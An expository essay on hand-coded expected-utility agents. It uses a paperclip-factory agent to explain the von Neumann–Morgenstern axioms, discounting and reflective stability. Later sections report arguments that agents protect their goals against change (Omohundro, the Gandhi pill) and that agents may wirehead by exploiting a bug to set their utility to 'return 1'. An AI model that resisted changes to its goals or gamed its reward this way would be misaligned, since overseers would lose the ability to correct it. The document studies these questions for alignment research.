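# Reflective stability and internal coherence of hand-coded expected-utility agents

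## How the agent is built and how it chooses

An expected-utility agent assigns a number to every possible outcome, estimates how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average. The idea comes from decision theory, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it an axiomatic basis in 1944. Economists use it to model how people choose, or ought to. Artificial intelligence researchers also use it to design machines. They write a numerical function that specifies what the machine should bring about, give the machine a way to predict the effects of its actions, and have it calculate which action to take.

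A sufficiently capable machine of this kind could also change its own program, including the part that holds its goal. Whether it would do so is a question of reflective stability. Roughly, a property of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent, when able to rewrite itself, would accept only versions that keep that property. The answer depends on exactly what the agent calculates when it compares actions, so that calculation has to be explained first.

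### Four parts and six lines

The agent has a world-model, which takes the history so far (the agent's past actions and observations) together with a candidate action, and returns the possible outcomes with their probabilities. It has a utility function, which takes an outcome and returns a number, higher being better by the agent's lights. A search runs through the available actions. Finally there is a decision rule: pick the action with the highest expected utility, the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the formula is

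$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

and the agent takes the action for which this sum is largest. As a program:

```
function choose(history):
    for each action a in ACTIONS:
        score[a] = 0
        for each (outcome, p) in world_model(history, a):
            score[a] = score[a] + p * utility(outcome)
    return the action with the highest score
```

If two actions tie for the highest score, the program may return either. The agent "prefers" one action to another only in the sense that the first has a higher score.

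*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) defines an agent in nearly these terms: a model, a utility function, a weighting of future times, a set of actions and a set of observations, with the pick-the-highest rule on top. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same structure and describes the agent by its policy, the rule that determines which action it takes after each possible history. Running the six lines on every possible history and recording the answers would produce the policy, so it is not a fifth part of the agent.

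"Hand-coded" means that programmers wrote the utility function and the decision rule, rather than producing them through training. Hibbard expects complex agents to learn their world-models, however, because the physical world is too complicated and changeable for anyone to program a model in advance. The utility function has to be in place from the first time step, so the programmers must state a goal in terms of a model that does not exist yet. Hibbard proposes that they write specifications (a verbal description, some images, a table of numbers) and that the agent later match these to structures in the model it has learned. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. This difficulty does not arise in chess, because the programmers can supply a complete model of the game at the start.

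In the formula, P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome *supposing* the agent takes the action, and decision theorists disagree about how to interpret "supposing". Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability, so they rate an action higher if taking it is evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theorists count only what the action would bring about. The two theories can recommend different actions in cases like Robert Nozick's, in which a reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in a box or left it empty, depending on what she expects the chooser to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the theories agree whenever the action carries no information about the background facts and those facts, together with the action, determine how likely each outcome is. The choice between factory machines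 meets both conditions.

### The clip-making agent

Suppose an agent runs a factory, and its programmers have given it the single goal of making paperclips. Each day gets a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the factory's capacity that went into making them. The paperclip maximiser is a common example in writing about AI, and a practical one. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions in passing that no human could write down an exact formula for their own preferences, but someone might manage it for a paperclip maximiser.

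The agent has to choose between two machines for a day's production. The first is dependable and will give a day worth 0.6. The second comes from a bad supplier. Half of the supplier's machines work perfectly and give a day worth 1.0, and the other half are faulty and give a day worth 0.1. The agent's world-model puts equal probability on each case, so the sums are

- dependable machine: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6
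- risky machine: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

and it takes the dependable one. The margin is thin. If the world-model put the chance of a perfect machine at 5 in 9 (about 56 percent), the two would tie, and at anything above that the agent would take the risk.

The agent's choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the programmers had scored each day by the *square* of the capacity share, a full day would still beat a 0.6 day, which would still beat a 0.1 day, but the dependable machine would be worth 0.36 and the risky one 0.505, so the agent would buy from the bad supplier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. With utilities of 5 for dry but encumbered, 0 for wet and 10 for dry and unencumbered, taking the umbrella wins by 5 to 4.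 With utilities of 4, 2 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home wins by 4.4 to 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't affect the choice. For example, tripling the clip-making agent's original scores and adding 7 gives 8.8 for the dependable machine and 8.65 for the risky one, so the dependable machine still wins.

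A common defence of averaging appeals to the long run, but it covers fewer decisions than it seems to. Someone who takes the same gamble repeatedly is overwhelmingly likely to end up with an average gain close to its expected value, so a thousand factories with risky machines would average about 0.55 and a thousand with dependable ones 0.6. However, many decisions come up only once, and repeated trials are often not independent. The defence that matters for what follows looks instead at how an agent's choices fit together.

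### What coherence requires

Here, an agent is coherent if all its choices follow from one set of probabilities and one utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any list of outcomes with probabilities attached, so each of the two machines is a lottery. They arrived at four conditions that a person's preferences must meet for the person to be coherent.

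The first is completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equal, and it never fails to compare them. The second, transitivity, requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. (An agent with circular preferences might pay for each step of a trade that brings it back to where it began, the so-called money pump.)

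Continuity requires that, for any three lotteries, one good, one middling and one bad, some mixture of the good and the bad is exactly as good as the middling one. This rules out outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however small, is acceptable for an ordinary gain. People often object that they would never risk their lives for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the standard reply that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

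Critics attack the independence condition most. It requires that if A is better than B, then A mixed with some third lottery is better than B mixed with that same lottery in the same proportion. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a power cut that will leave the factory idle whichever machine it has. The dependable machine is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the risky one 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. The gap has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.04, but the dependable machine is still better, so the possible power cut is no reason to change machines.

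A set of preferences meets the four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all the lotteries as the preferences do. That function is unique, apart from the stretching and shifting described above. The proof that the conditions guarantee such a function builds it from the preferences. The best outcome gets the number 1 and the worst gets 0. Any outcome in between gets the probability that would make the agent indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. If the clip-making agent is indifferent between a 0.6 day for certain and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of a full day and a 40 percent chance of an idle one, the 0.6 day gets the number 0.6. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves this half of the theorem, including the uniqueness, in Lean 4, a language in which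 a computer checks every step of a proof.

### Why this agent is coherent by construction

Li formalised the direction of the theorem that is more useful for studying people, from the four conditions to a utility function. A theorist can't observe a person's utility function directly and has to infer it from their choices. A hand-coded agent's utility function is already known, so it is more useful to start there and show that the agent's choices meet the four conditions. Peterson proves this direction in the third and last part of his proof in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, and the reasoning is short for the clip-making agent.

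The program turns each lottery into a single number. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, which gives completeness. "At least as large as" is transitive among numbers, so it is transitive among the lotteries that the numbers rank. For continuity, take days worth 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. As the chance of the 1.0 day goes from nothing to certainty, the expected utility of the mixture climbs in a straight line from 0.1 to 1.0, and somewhere on the way it has to pass 0.6. It does so at 5 in 9, the same break-even chance as before. Independence follows from the fact that expected utility is a sum. Write α for the weight on A or B and 1 − α for the weight on the third lottery, C. Then

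$$EU(\text{A mixed with C}) - EU(\text{B mixed with C}) = \alpha\,[EU(A) - EU(B)]$$

because C contributes the same amount to both and drops out. A positive α cannot change the sign.

People often violate independence. In the best-known case, Maurice Allais's problem, there are a hundred tickets, and the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain sum. In the second choice, the same 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves 34 tickets paying $2,400 against 33 paying $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the larger prize. No utility function produces this pair of choices. The 66 tickets add equal amounts to both options each time, so both choices come down to the same comparison, 0.34 × U($2,400) against 0.33 × U($2,500) + 0.01 × U($0). People dispute whether choosing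 this way is irrational, since the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a sure thing may be a real harm. An agent that computes the six lines correctly could not make both choices unless its programmers had written something like regret into its description of the outcomes.

Philosophers also argue over whether someone who can be *represented* as maximising a utility function actually *has* one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several who think not, since the same choices also fit other, stranger representations. The argument hardly applies to a hand-coded agent, a rare case in which the function is in the source code and the agent chooses by running it.

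Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, like the odds in a casino, whereas the agent gets its probabilities from its own world-model. In 1954 Leonard Savage addressed this by finding conditions on preferences that yield a unique set of probabilities as well as a utility function. The clip-making agent only needs to use the same world-model in every calculation. A more serious qualification is that the argument holds only if the agent does all of its calculations exactly. AIXI, a mathematically ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined, maximises expected value over all computable environments, and no computer can run it. Any agent that somebody could build has to approximate. If its search misses the best action on Monday and finds it on Tuesday, in the same circumstances, its choices no longer all follow from one utility function. So although the design is coherent by construction,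 a real machine is coherent only to the extent that its calculations are accurate.

### What coherence leaves open

None of the four conditions specifies what the agent should want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this sort of decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside whether the agent's desires are appropriate and its beliefs reasonable. An agent that scored its days by the temperature of the loading bay would be just as coherent as one that scored them by paperclips or human welfare.

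Everitt and colleagues show that coherence alone excludes little, because any policy maximises some utility function. The function gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Even an agent that switches the factory lights on and off for ever maximises such a function perfectly. So if an observer may choose the utility function after watching the behaviour, calling an agent a utility maximiser is uninformative. The description becomes informative when what counts as an outcome is fixed in advance, as the programmers of a hand-coded agent have done. The clip-making agent gives equal scores to two days with equal paperclip output, even if the factory poisoned a river on one of them, because its utility function doesn't refer to rivers.

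A coherent agent can still choose badly. Suppose the supplier has improved, and nine in ten of its machines are now perfect. The risky machine is now worth 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, but the agent's world-model still puts the odds at even, so the agent computes 0.55 and buys the dependable machine, which is worth 0.6. This choice is coherent because it follows exactly from the agent's probabilities and utilities, but the probabilities are wrong. If the agent learns only from machines it has owned, it may stay wrong for a long time, since it never buys the risky machine and so never sees evidence of the improvement. The search can also lead to bad choices, because the agent doesn't score an action that is missing from its list, however good that action would have been.

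### Adding up the days

So far the agent has looked one day ahead. An agent that runs a factory indefinitely needs a way to compare whole futures, and simply adding up the daily scores will not do, since 0.6 a day for ever and 0.1 a day for ever both add up to infinity. The usual remedy is geometric discounting. Choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and multiply each day's score by γ once for every day of delay:

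$$U = u_1 + \gamma u_2 + \gamma^2 u_3 + \dots = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} u_t$$

Here the clip-making agent has a discount factor, γ, of 0.9. With the dependable machine, today contributes 0.6 to the total, tomorrow 0.54, the day after 0.486, and so on. The future from tomorrow onwards looks the same as the future from today, only a day later, so the total S satisfies S = 0.6 + 0.9 × S, which gives S = 6. By the same reasoning, a constant score of 1 would give 10, and no future can be worth more than that to this agent. Everitt and colleagues write this upper limit as 1/(1 − γ).

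The discount factor determines how far ahead the agent looks. At 0.9, the thirtieth day has a weight of about 0.05, and all later days together can add at most 0.42 to a total that can reach 10. A factor of 0.99 would raise the maximum total to 100 and make the agent look about ten times as far ahead. Under geometric discounting, each day weighs 0.9 times as much as the day before it, however far off the two days are, so the passing of time alone does not reverse the agent's ranking of two plans, as it can under some other ways of discounting.

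The agent remains coherent when it plans beyond a single day. The outcomes are now entire futures, the utility of each is its discounted total, and the ceiling ensures that the averages exist. If the agent must keep whichever machine it buys, the dependable one is worth 6 and the risky one is worth either 10 or 1 with equal chance, an average of 5.5. The agent therefore prefers the dependable machine, as it does for a single day.

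If the agent can swap machines for free after the first day, it can buy the risky machine and find out whether it is perfect. If it is, the agent keeps it, for a total of 10. If not, the agent gets 0.1 today and changes to the dependable machine tomorrow, for a total of 0.1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. The average of 10 and 5.5 is 7.75, well above 6, so the agent should now take the gamble it turned down before. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that an expected-utility maximiser will always seek out free evidence that may bear on its decision.

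The swap also shows that the agent can no longer score actions one at a time, because the value of buying the risky machine today depends on what the agent will do tomorrow. Everitt and colleagues therefore define value as the expected score of the present step plus γ times the value of everything the policy does afterwards. The figure of 7.75 depends on the agent's prediction that tomorrow it will still score its days by paperclips and will swap the machine if it is faulty. If tomorrow's agent kept the faulty machine, that branch would be worth 1 instead of 5.5, and the value of the gamble would return to 5.5, below that of the dependable machine.

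## What reflective stability means

The figure of 7.75 assumed that tomorrow's agent would still score its days by paperclips. An agent that can rewrite its own program has some control over whether that is true. It can change its policy or its utility function, which is self-modification, or it can build a new agent and hand over the factory. Either way, the agent that runs the factory afterwards is its successor. Today's agent evaluates installing a successor as it would any other action. It uses its world-model to predict what the successor would do and its own utility function to score the result.

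Eliezer Yudkowsky defined reflective stability in an entry of that name in the online encyclopedia Arbital. An agent is reflectively stable in some regard if, given a choice of successors, it will build only ones that think as it does in that regard. Reflective consistency is weaker and requires only that the agent would approve at least one successor like itself.

Both are conditions on a set. Let *M* be the successors the agent could install, App(*A*) the members of *M* that agent *A* approves, and *P* all the agents that have the property in question. For an agent *A* that has the property itself,

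$$\text{consistency:}\quad \mathrm{App}(A) \cap P \neq \varnothing \qquad\qquad \text{stability:}\quad \mathrm{App}(A) \subseteq P$$

Consistency means that at least one approved successor has the property, and stability means that all of them do. (An agent that approves nothing would meet the second condition trivially, so stability should also require that it approves something. With that addition, every stable property is consistent.)

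Since both conditions mention *P*, calling an agent "reflectively stable" requires saying in what respect. Suppose the clip-making agent decides by causal decision theory, which in some situations recommends switching to a different decision theory. In such a situation, the agent's goal would be stable but its decision theory would not, because its successor would still make paperclips but would decide by a different rule.

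Writers use different terms for these ideas. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote of agents that "tile", meaning that each approves the construction of a very similar agent, so the design repeats. Abram Demski, in *seeking collaborators*, gives "reflective consistency" as another name for the tiling problem, but he describes a guarantee that self-modification will preserve certain properties, which is closer to stability as defined here.

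### A satisficer and a maximiser

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility passes a set threshold. Suppose the programmers had given the factory agent this rule, with a threshold of 0.5, and it must choose which program will run the factory tomorrow.

That program will have three plans to choose from. It can use the risky machine, worth 0.55, or the dependable one, worth 0.6. It can also rearrange the production line, which is worth 0.9 because it has a 90 percent chance of giving a full day's output and a 10 percent chance of jamming and giving nothing. A satisficing successor stops at the first plan that passes, and the risky machine is first on its list. A maximising successor compares all three and rearranges the line. Of two other candidates with different goals, one is designed to make only staples and the other to divide the factory's capacity three to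 two between paperclips and staples. Both would also rearrange the line, so the second would give paperclips three fifths of 0.9, or 0.54.

| Successor | Expected paperclip score | Satisficer, threshold 0.5 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | 0.9 | approves | approves |
| Paperclip satisficer | 0.55 | approves | rejects |
| Mixed paperclip and staple maximiser | 0.54 | approves | rejects |
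| Staple maximiser | 0 | rejects | rejects |

Satisficing is reflectively consistent because the satisficer approves another satisficer as its successor, but it is not reflectively stable because the satisficer also approves a maximiser. The satisficer's goal can change too, because a successor that gives two fifths of its output to staples still passes the threshold.

A maximiser approves a successor only if no other option scores higher. With these four candidates, it approves only the paperclip maximiser, so both its goal and its rule survive. Yudkowsky uses the paperclip maximiser as his example of a stable goal. He claims stability only under ordinary circumstances, which exclude cases such as a customer paying factories to stop caring about paperclips. Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this claim for agents that foresee the effects of self-modification and judge the future by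 their current utility function.

The satisficer's rule allows three of the successors in the table, so the table doesn't show which one the satisficer would install. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that it will tend towards the maximiser. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so having a maximiser is worth at least as much, unless others penalise maximisers as such. If the plan that would meet the threshold is complicated and rewriting the code is simple, the easiest way to meet the threshold is to become a maximiser and leave the planning to it. Readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that staying a satisficer may not be enough to meet the threshold. His argument shows that the satisficer's rule permits the change, which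 is a weaker claim than the one in the title.

In one case, though, becoming a maximiser is the satisficer's only acceptable choice. A commenter called BruceyB imagined a game show whose contestant is a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. A satisficer who wins the toss will take the 9, because that meets her threshold. Before the toss, remaining a satisficer is therefore worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which falls below the threshold, while becoming a maximiser is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it. Of these two options she approves only becoming a maximiser, so satisficing is not even consistent here.

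The case depends on the satisficer choosing one move at a time. If it chose a whole strategy before the toss and kept to it, it could adopt "turn down the first prize" without rewriting itself. Armstrong concluded that satisficers that choose whole strategies would often behave as maximisers anyway. Another commenter pointed out that the two would still differ when several strategies meet the satisficer's threshold, because the satisficer would still choose among them in its original way.

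Some people use "satisficer" for a different design, an agent whose *utility* stops rising at a certain point. If the factory agent counted any day above 0.5 as 0.5 and then maximised, the dependable machine would be worth 0.5, the rearranged line 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the risky machine 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. The agent would choose the dependable machine and reject the ordinary paperclip maximiser, which would rearrange the line. Armstrong and one of his critics eventually agreed that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and that the rest of their disagreement was about words.

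### Which successors count as similar, and what approval means

Yudkowsky's phrase "thinks similarly" leaves open how finely to describe the property. Suppose a successor triples the clip-making agent's scores and adds 7. Its code is different but it makes the same choices, so the agent may well approve it. If the property is "has this exact utility function", the agent's goal then counts as unstable because of a trivial difference. A better description is "ranks all lotteries the way the original does". For beliefs, the agent would preserve the way it gets from its starting probabilities and its evidence to an estimate. It should still revise the estimate itself, such as that half of the supplier's machines are faulty, once it learns otherwise.

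A property can also be too broad to be informative. "Runs on a computer" is perfectly stable because every possible successor runs on a computer. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) avoid this problem in *Understanding Trust* by always stating which modifications are available and including some that would remove the property. Otherwise, a property can look stable only because of which modifications happen to be available. For example, if the satisficer could choose only between another satisficer and the staple maximiser, it would approve only the satisficer, and satisficing would look stable.

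A short menu can also make a stable goal look unstable. Suppose the factory's computer is failing and the only replacement comes with the mixed paperclip and staple program already installed. The paperclip maximiser values accepting it at 0.54 and leaving the factory idle at 0, so it accepts, and its successor has a different goal. This hardly shows that the original goal was unstable, since the agent would have installed a pure paperclip maximiser if it could. For the definition to give sensible answers, the menu has to include at least one successor that keeps the property and takes no more resources to install than the others.

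Ties between successors cause a subtler problem. Suppose a successor values thumbtacks as well as paperclips, but the factory has no thumbtack press and, according to the world-model, never will. This successor would score 0.9, the same as the pure paperclip maximiser, so the six-line program could return either. The agent does not meet a strict reading of Yudkowsky's definition, because it might install a successor with a different goal. (If the world-model gave even a small chance to a press arriving and drawing capacity away from paperclips, the pure version would score higher.) Demski and colleagues use a weaker test that allows ties, in which one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the opportunity.

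Their simplest theorem, about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, shows why they settle for this. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no modification. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and then act as the altered robot would have acted. If an agent's rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it is built, the two policies have equal expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, but it may be indifferent.

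Demski and colleagues also warn that a desirable property will not usually persist on its own, because any argument that it does will rely on other properties of the agent, which must also persist. In the factory, for example, the paperclip goal was safe from change in the maximiser but not in the satisficer, though both had the same utility function. If a maximiser adopted a threshold, its goal would survive that change but might not survive the next.

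### Locked goals and goals that have not changed yet

Stability concerns which successors an agent would approve, not whether the agent can be changed. If programmers stored a satisficer's decision rule in read-only memory, it would still approve of maximisers. Read-only memory might not even prevent much, because, as one of Armstrong's commenters observed, a satisficer that can't modify its own code could build a maximiser instead. Conversely, a stable goal can change without the agent's approval. A technician could overwrite the clip-making agent's utility function, or a memory fault could corrupt it.

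A goal or rule may also stay the same by luck. Suppose the satisficer has run the factory for a thousand days without altering itself, because "carry on as before" came first on its list of plans each morning and scored 0.55. If "become a maximiser" comes first the next day, the satisficer will become one, so its rule was never stable. A long period without self-modification is therefore weak evidence of stability unless the agent had other successors available, could predict what they would do, and would have rejected them wherever they came on the list.

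### Why reflection doesn't repair a wrong goal

An agent can be reflectively stable whether its goal is good or bad. In his entry, Yudkowsky notes that some people wish for reflectively *unstable* agents because they dislike the thought of a paperclip maximiser remaining one. But stability is neutral about which goal is preserved. Suppose a second factory has an agent identical to the first except that it scores its days by staples. The first agent scores a paperclip successor at 0.9 and a staple successor at 0, and the second agent's scores are reversed. Each agent approves only a successor with its own goal, and neither calculation gives any general reason to favour paperclips over staples.

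Yudkowsky (2016) calls this situation a "reflectively consistent degree of freedom". A self-modifying agent has one wherever it could have any of several properties and would, other things being equal, keep whichever one it had. He calls the freedom in utility functions Humean, after David Hume, who held that reason alone does not determine what to want.

Mistakes in these places therefore don't correct themselves as the agent improves. Yudkowsky contrasts them with failings such as losing to humans at poker or crashing when shown a picture of a dolphin. A self-improving agent would probably fix those without special effort, since almost any goal is easier to achieve without them. The clip-making agent would likewise have reason to stop underrating an improved supplier, because that error means fewer paperclips. Leaving the river out of the utility function doesn't reduce the number of paperclips,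 and even if the agent learned enough chemistry to predict exactly what its waste does to the fish, the prediction would not affect its scores.

The programmers also could not solve this by adding "avoid harmful side effects" and relying on the agent to work out the rest. Which side effects are harmful depends on what people value, and Yudkowsky argues that even a great deal of knowledge about the world may not yield a simple description of those values.

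He extends the idea from goals to probabilities and decision theories. An agent that updates its probabilities on evidence will want successors that start from the same probabilities, or from updated versions of them. If the starting probabilities make it give in to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for money and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it outweighs the payment, becoming more intelligent may not fix this. An agent may also replace its original decision theory, but more than one decision theory is consistent under reflection, and the one it ends up with can depend on the one it started with. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* makes a similar point about moral reasoning that revises itself until it no longer tends to change. Such reasoning can stop at many different points, some of which are stable but not nice.

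Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, accepted the concept in a comment on the Arbital entry but disagreed about what to do. He thought that working out the right settings and building them in was less promising than building a system that defers to human judgment, or to the judgments people would reach on reflection, and that will replace its interim decision theory and starting probabilities accordingly. He argued that designers already need techniques for deferring to people about values, and that the same techniques should cover decision theory and starting probabilities. Yudkowsky answered that this may only move the problem into the system's model of the humans. If its builders have never heard of Pascal's mugging, the system might learn a general rule that fits everything they approved of and then fail on that case. Christiano replied that he wasn't imagining superintelligences,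 and would be just as comfortable having the discussion about existing machine learning systems.

Christiano's proposal would reduce the number of settings that the programmers of a hand-coded agent have to get right, but they would still have to specify whose judgment counts and how the agent should find out what that judgment is. A mistake in either would be as stable as a preference for staples.

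## Why the agent keeps its utility function

Access to its own program is not enough to make a machine abandon the goal its programmers gave it, though people often expect it to. The paperclip maximiser would have to choose to rewrite its goal, and it makes every choice by predicting how many paperclips will result. It therefore scored a staple-making successor at 0 and rejected it. Whether a maximiser always refuses such a change depends on how its program evaluates the future, and some natural ways of writing that program lead it to accept.

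### The informal argument

The usual argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is to protect the utility function. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work as well.

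Omohundro starts from the lasting effects of an agent rewriting its own code. A faster algorithm helps on every later day, so the agent has a strong reason to improve its code. But a rewrite that shifts its goal, even slightly, also affects every later day, and by the agent's present standard it may do damage on all of them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it. He says the best way to maximise your utility "is to maximize your utility, not some other utility", though he allows for a few odd exceptions.

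The agent also resists milder changes. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot that values only winning games of chess. If someone tried to make it value checkers too, it would resist, because the change would lead it to play less chess. The paperclip maximiser had the same reason to reject a successor that divided the factory between paperclips and staples.

Omohundro also thinks that a self-modifying agent will want its goal written out explicitly. Its later versions will modify themselves too, and those changes can serve the present goal only if that goal is clear. A hand-coded agent's goal is explicit from the start.

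Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* sets out Yudkowsky's illustration of the argument, which uses Gandhi. Gandhi does not want people to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill. He refuses because he expects that he would murder people after taking it. To decide this, he only has to compare how many people die if he takes the pill with how many die if he doesn't. He doesn't need to be attached to his own character or afraid of change.

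The example assumes that Gandhi foresees what the pill will do to his behaviour and that he judges the result by the values he has now. If he mistook the pill for an aspirin, his horror of murder wouldn't protect him. If he judged the result by how satisfied his later self would be, the pill might look attractive, since the later Gandhi would be getting what he wanted. An agent that keeps its goal for Gandhi's reasons must likewise predict how a rewrite will change its behaviour and score that behaviour by its present utility function. Arbital adds that such an agent will *want* a stable goal, but that achieving one also takes skill at rewriting code.

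Many existing designs lack one premise or the other. *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives examples from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Model-free learners estimate from experience how good an action tends to be, without predicting what will follow from it. Q-learning, a common method, estimates an action's value by assuming that the program will then follow the best policy found so far, whether or not it will. Neither method is designed to predict what a rewritten version of the program would do.

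### Actions that also choose the next program

Everitt and colleagues made the argument exact by building self-modification into the definition of an action. In the ordinary model, an agent acts on the world and receives an observation. In theirs, every action has two parts. One is a world action, such as buying a machine. The other is a choice of what will govern the agent at the next step, either a policy or a utility function:

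$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\ \pi_{t+1}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_t = (\check{a}_t,\ u_{t+1})$$

*ă* is the world action, π is the policy and *u* is the utility function. If the agent picks a new utility function, its successor follows whatever policy is best according to that function. To stay unchanged, the agent picks the policy or utility function it already has. The clip-making agent therefore chooses every day which agent will run the factory, and it usually chooses itself.

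The agent picks policies by name, and a computer program is a natural kind of name. A policy states what to do after each possible history, including which named policy to install next, so there are always more policies than names. The agent therefore cannot choose from every conceivable policy.

This definition of self-modification is broad. A robot that plugs itself into a terminal and patches its code has changed its future policy, and so has a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. But ordinary learning doesn't count. If the clip-making agent learns that its supplier has improved and starts buying the other machine, it is still following the same policy, because that policy already specified what to do after such a discovery.

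Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can install anything on the menu at any time. No real machine has that much control over itself, but they exaggerate on purpose. If an agent with every opportunity to rewrite itself declines, one with fewer opportunities should decline too. (This inference needs the present program to remain on the menu, as it did not in the case of the failing factory computer.)

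Another assumption is "modification-independence", which means that the agent's probabilities and utilities depend on its world actions and observations, not on which rewrites it has made. The clip-making agent meets this assumption as long as its score depends only on paperclips. Programmers could deduct points for every rewrite, but that would also discourage useful ones, such as a change that saves computing time without changing behaviour. A penalty that applies to exactly the harmful rewrites may be hard to write, and it is unnecessary if the agent declines those rewrites anyway.

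### Three ways to score a rewrite

What the agent does with its menu depends on its value function, the formula by which it rates an action together with everything that follows. Everitt and colleagues compare three. Write *h* for the history so far and *h′* for the history one step later, after an action *a* and the resulting observation. **E** is the average over possible observations, weighted by their probabilities in the world-model. In slightly simplified notation, the three formulas are

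$$\text{hedonistic:}\quad Q^{\pi}(h,a) = \mathbf{E}\big[\,u_{\text{next}}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]$$

$$\text{ignorant:}\quad Q^{\pi}(h,a) = \mathbf{E}\big[\,u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]$$

$$\text{realistic:}\quad Q(h,a) = \mathbf{E}\big[\,u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi_{\text{next}}}(h')\,\big]$$

*Q* is the value of an action, and *V* is the value of a history if the agent follows a given policy from there. Each formula adds the score of the present step to γ times the value of the rest. u_now is the agent's utility function when it makes the decision, and it stays fixed throughout the calculation. π is the policy that the agent is evaluating, while u_next and π_next are the utility function and policy that the action installs.

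The formulas therefore differ in whose utility function scores the future and whose policy acts in it, which gives a grid of four designs.

| | Present policy assumed to act | Installed policy assumed to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Present utility function scores** | Ignorant agent | Realistic agent |
| **Installed utility function scores** | Hedonistic agent | Hedonistic agent, second version |

A realistic Gandhi refuses the pill. An ignorant Gandhi hates murder just as much but predicts that he will behave the same whether or not he takes it, so he has no reason to refuse. A hedonistic Gandhi takes the pill because he expects the killings to satisfy his new desires well.

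An agent is "ignorant" in this sense if its value formula doesn't account for self-modification, even if its world-model describes self-modification in full. Everitt and colleagues expect designers to produce such agents when they think of the machine as separate from the world it acts on, so that its actions can't affect the machine itself. They associate hedonistic agents with reinforcement learning, where a designer may set the agent to collect the highest score at every step without fixing the function used to calculate that score.

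The clip-making agent's six-line program evaluates every predicted outcome with the utility function now in its code, so the agent belongs in the top row. The agent counts as realistic only if its world-model includes the computer it runs on and predicts that changing the code on that computer will change the agent's behaviour.

### An offer to return 1

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether its move was legal and whether anyone has just won. The designer expects it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function by typing a certain command instead of a move. The new function is "return 1", which gives everything the maximum score.

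Suppose the terminal through which the clip-making agent orders its supplies has the same bug. If the agent ignores the bug, the dependable machine goes on producing 0.6 a day, for a discounted total of 6. If the agent uses it, the new utility function takes effect overnight. From tomorrow, every day will score 1 whatever the successor does, so all its actions will tie and it will take the first one on its list. Suppose this produces a few stray paperclips, worth 0.05 a day by the old utility function. A constant 0.05 a day has a discounted total of 0.5. Today's production is 0.6 in either case.

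| Agent | Value of declining | Value of accepting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | accepts |
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 | may do either |
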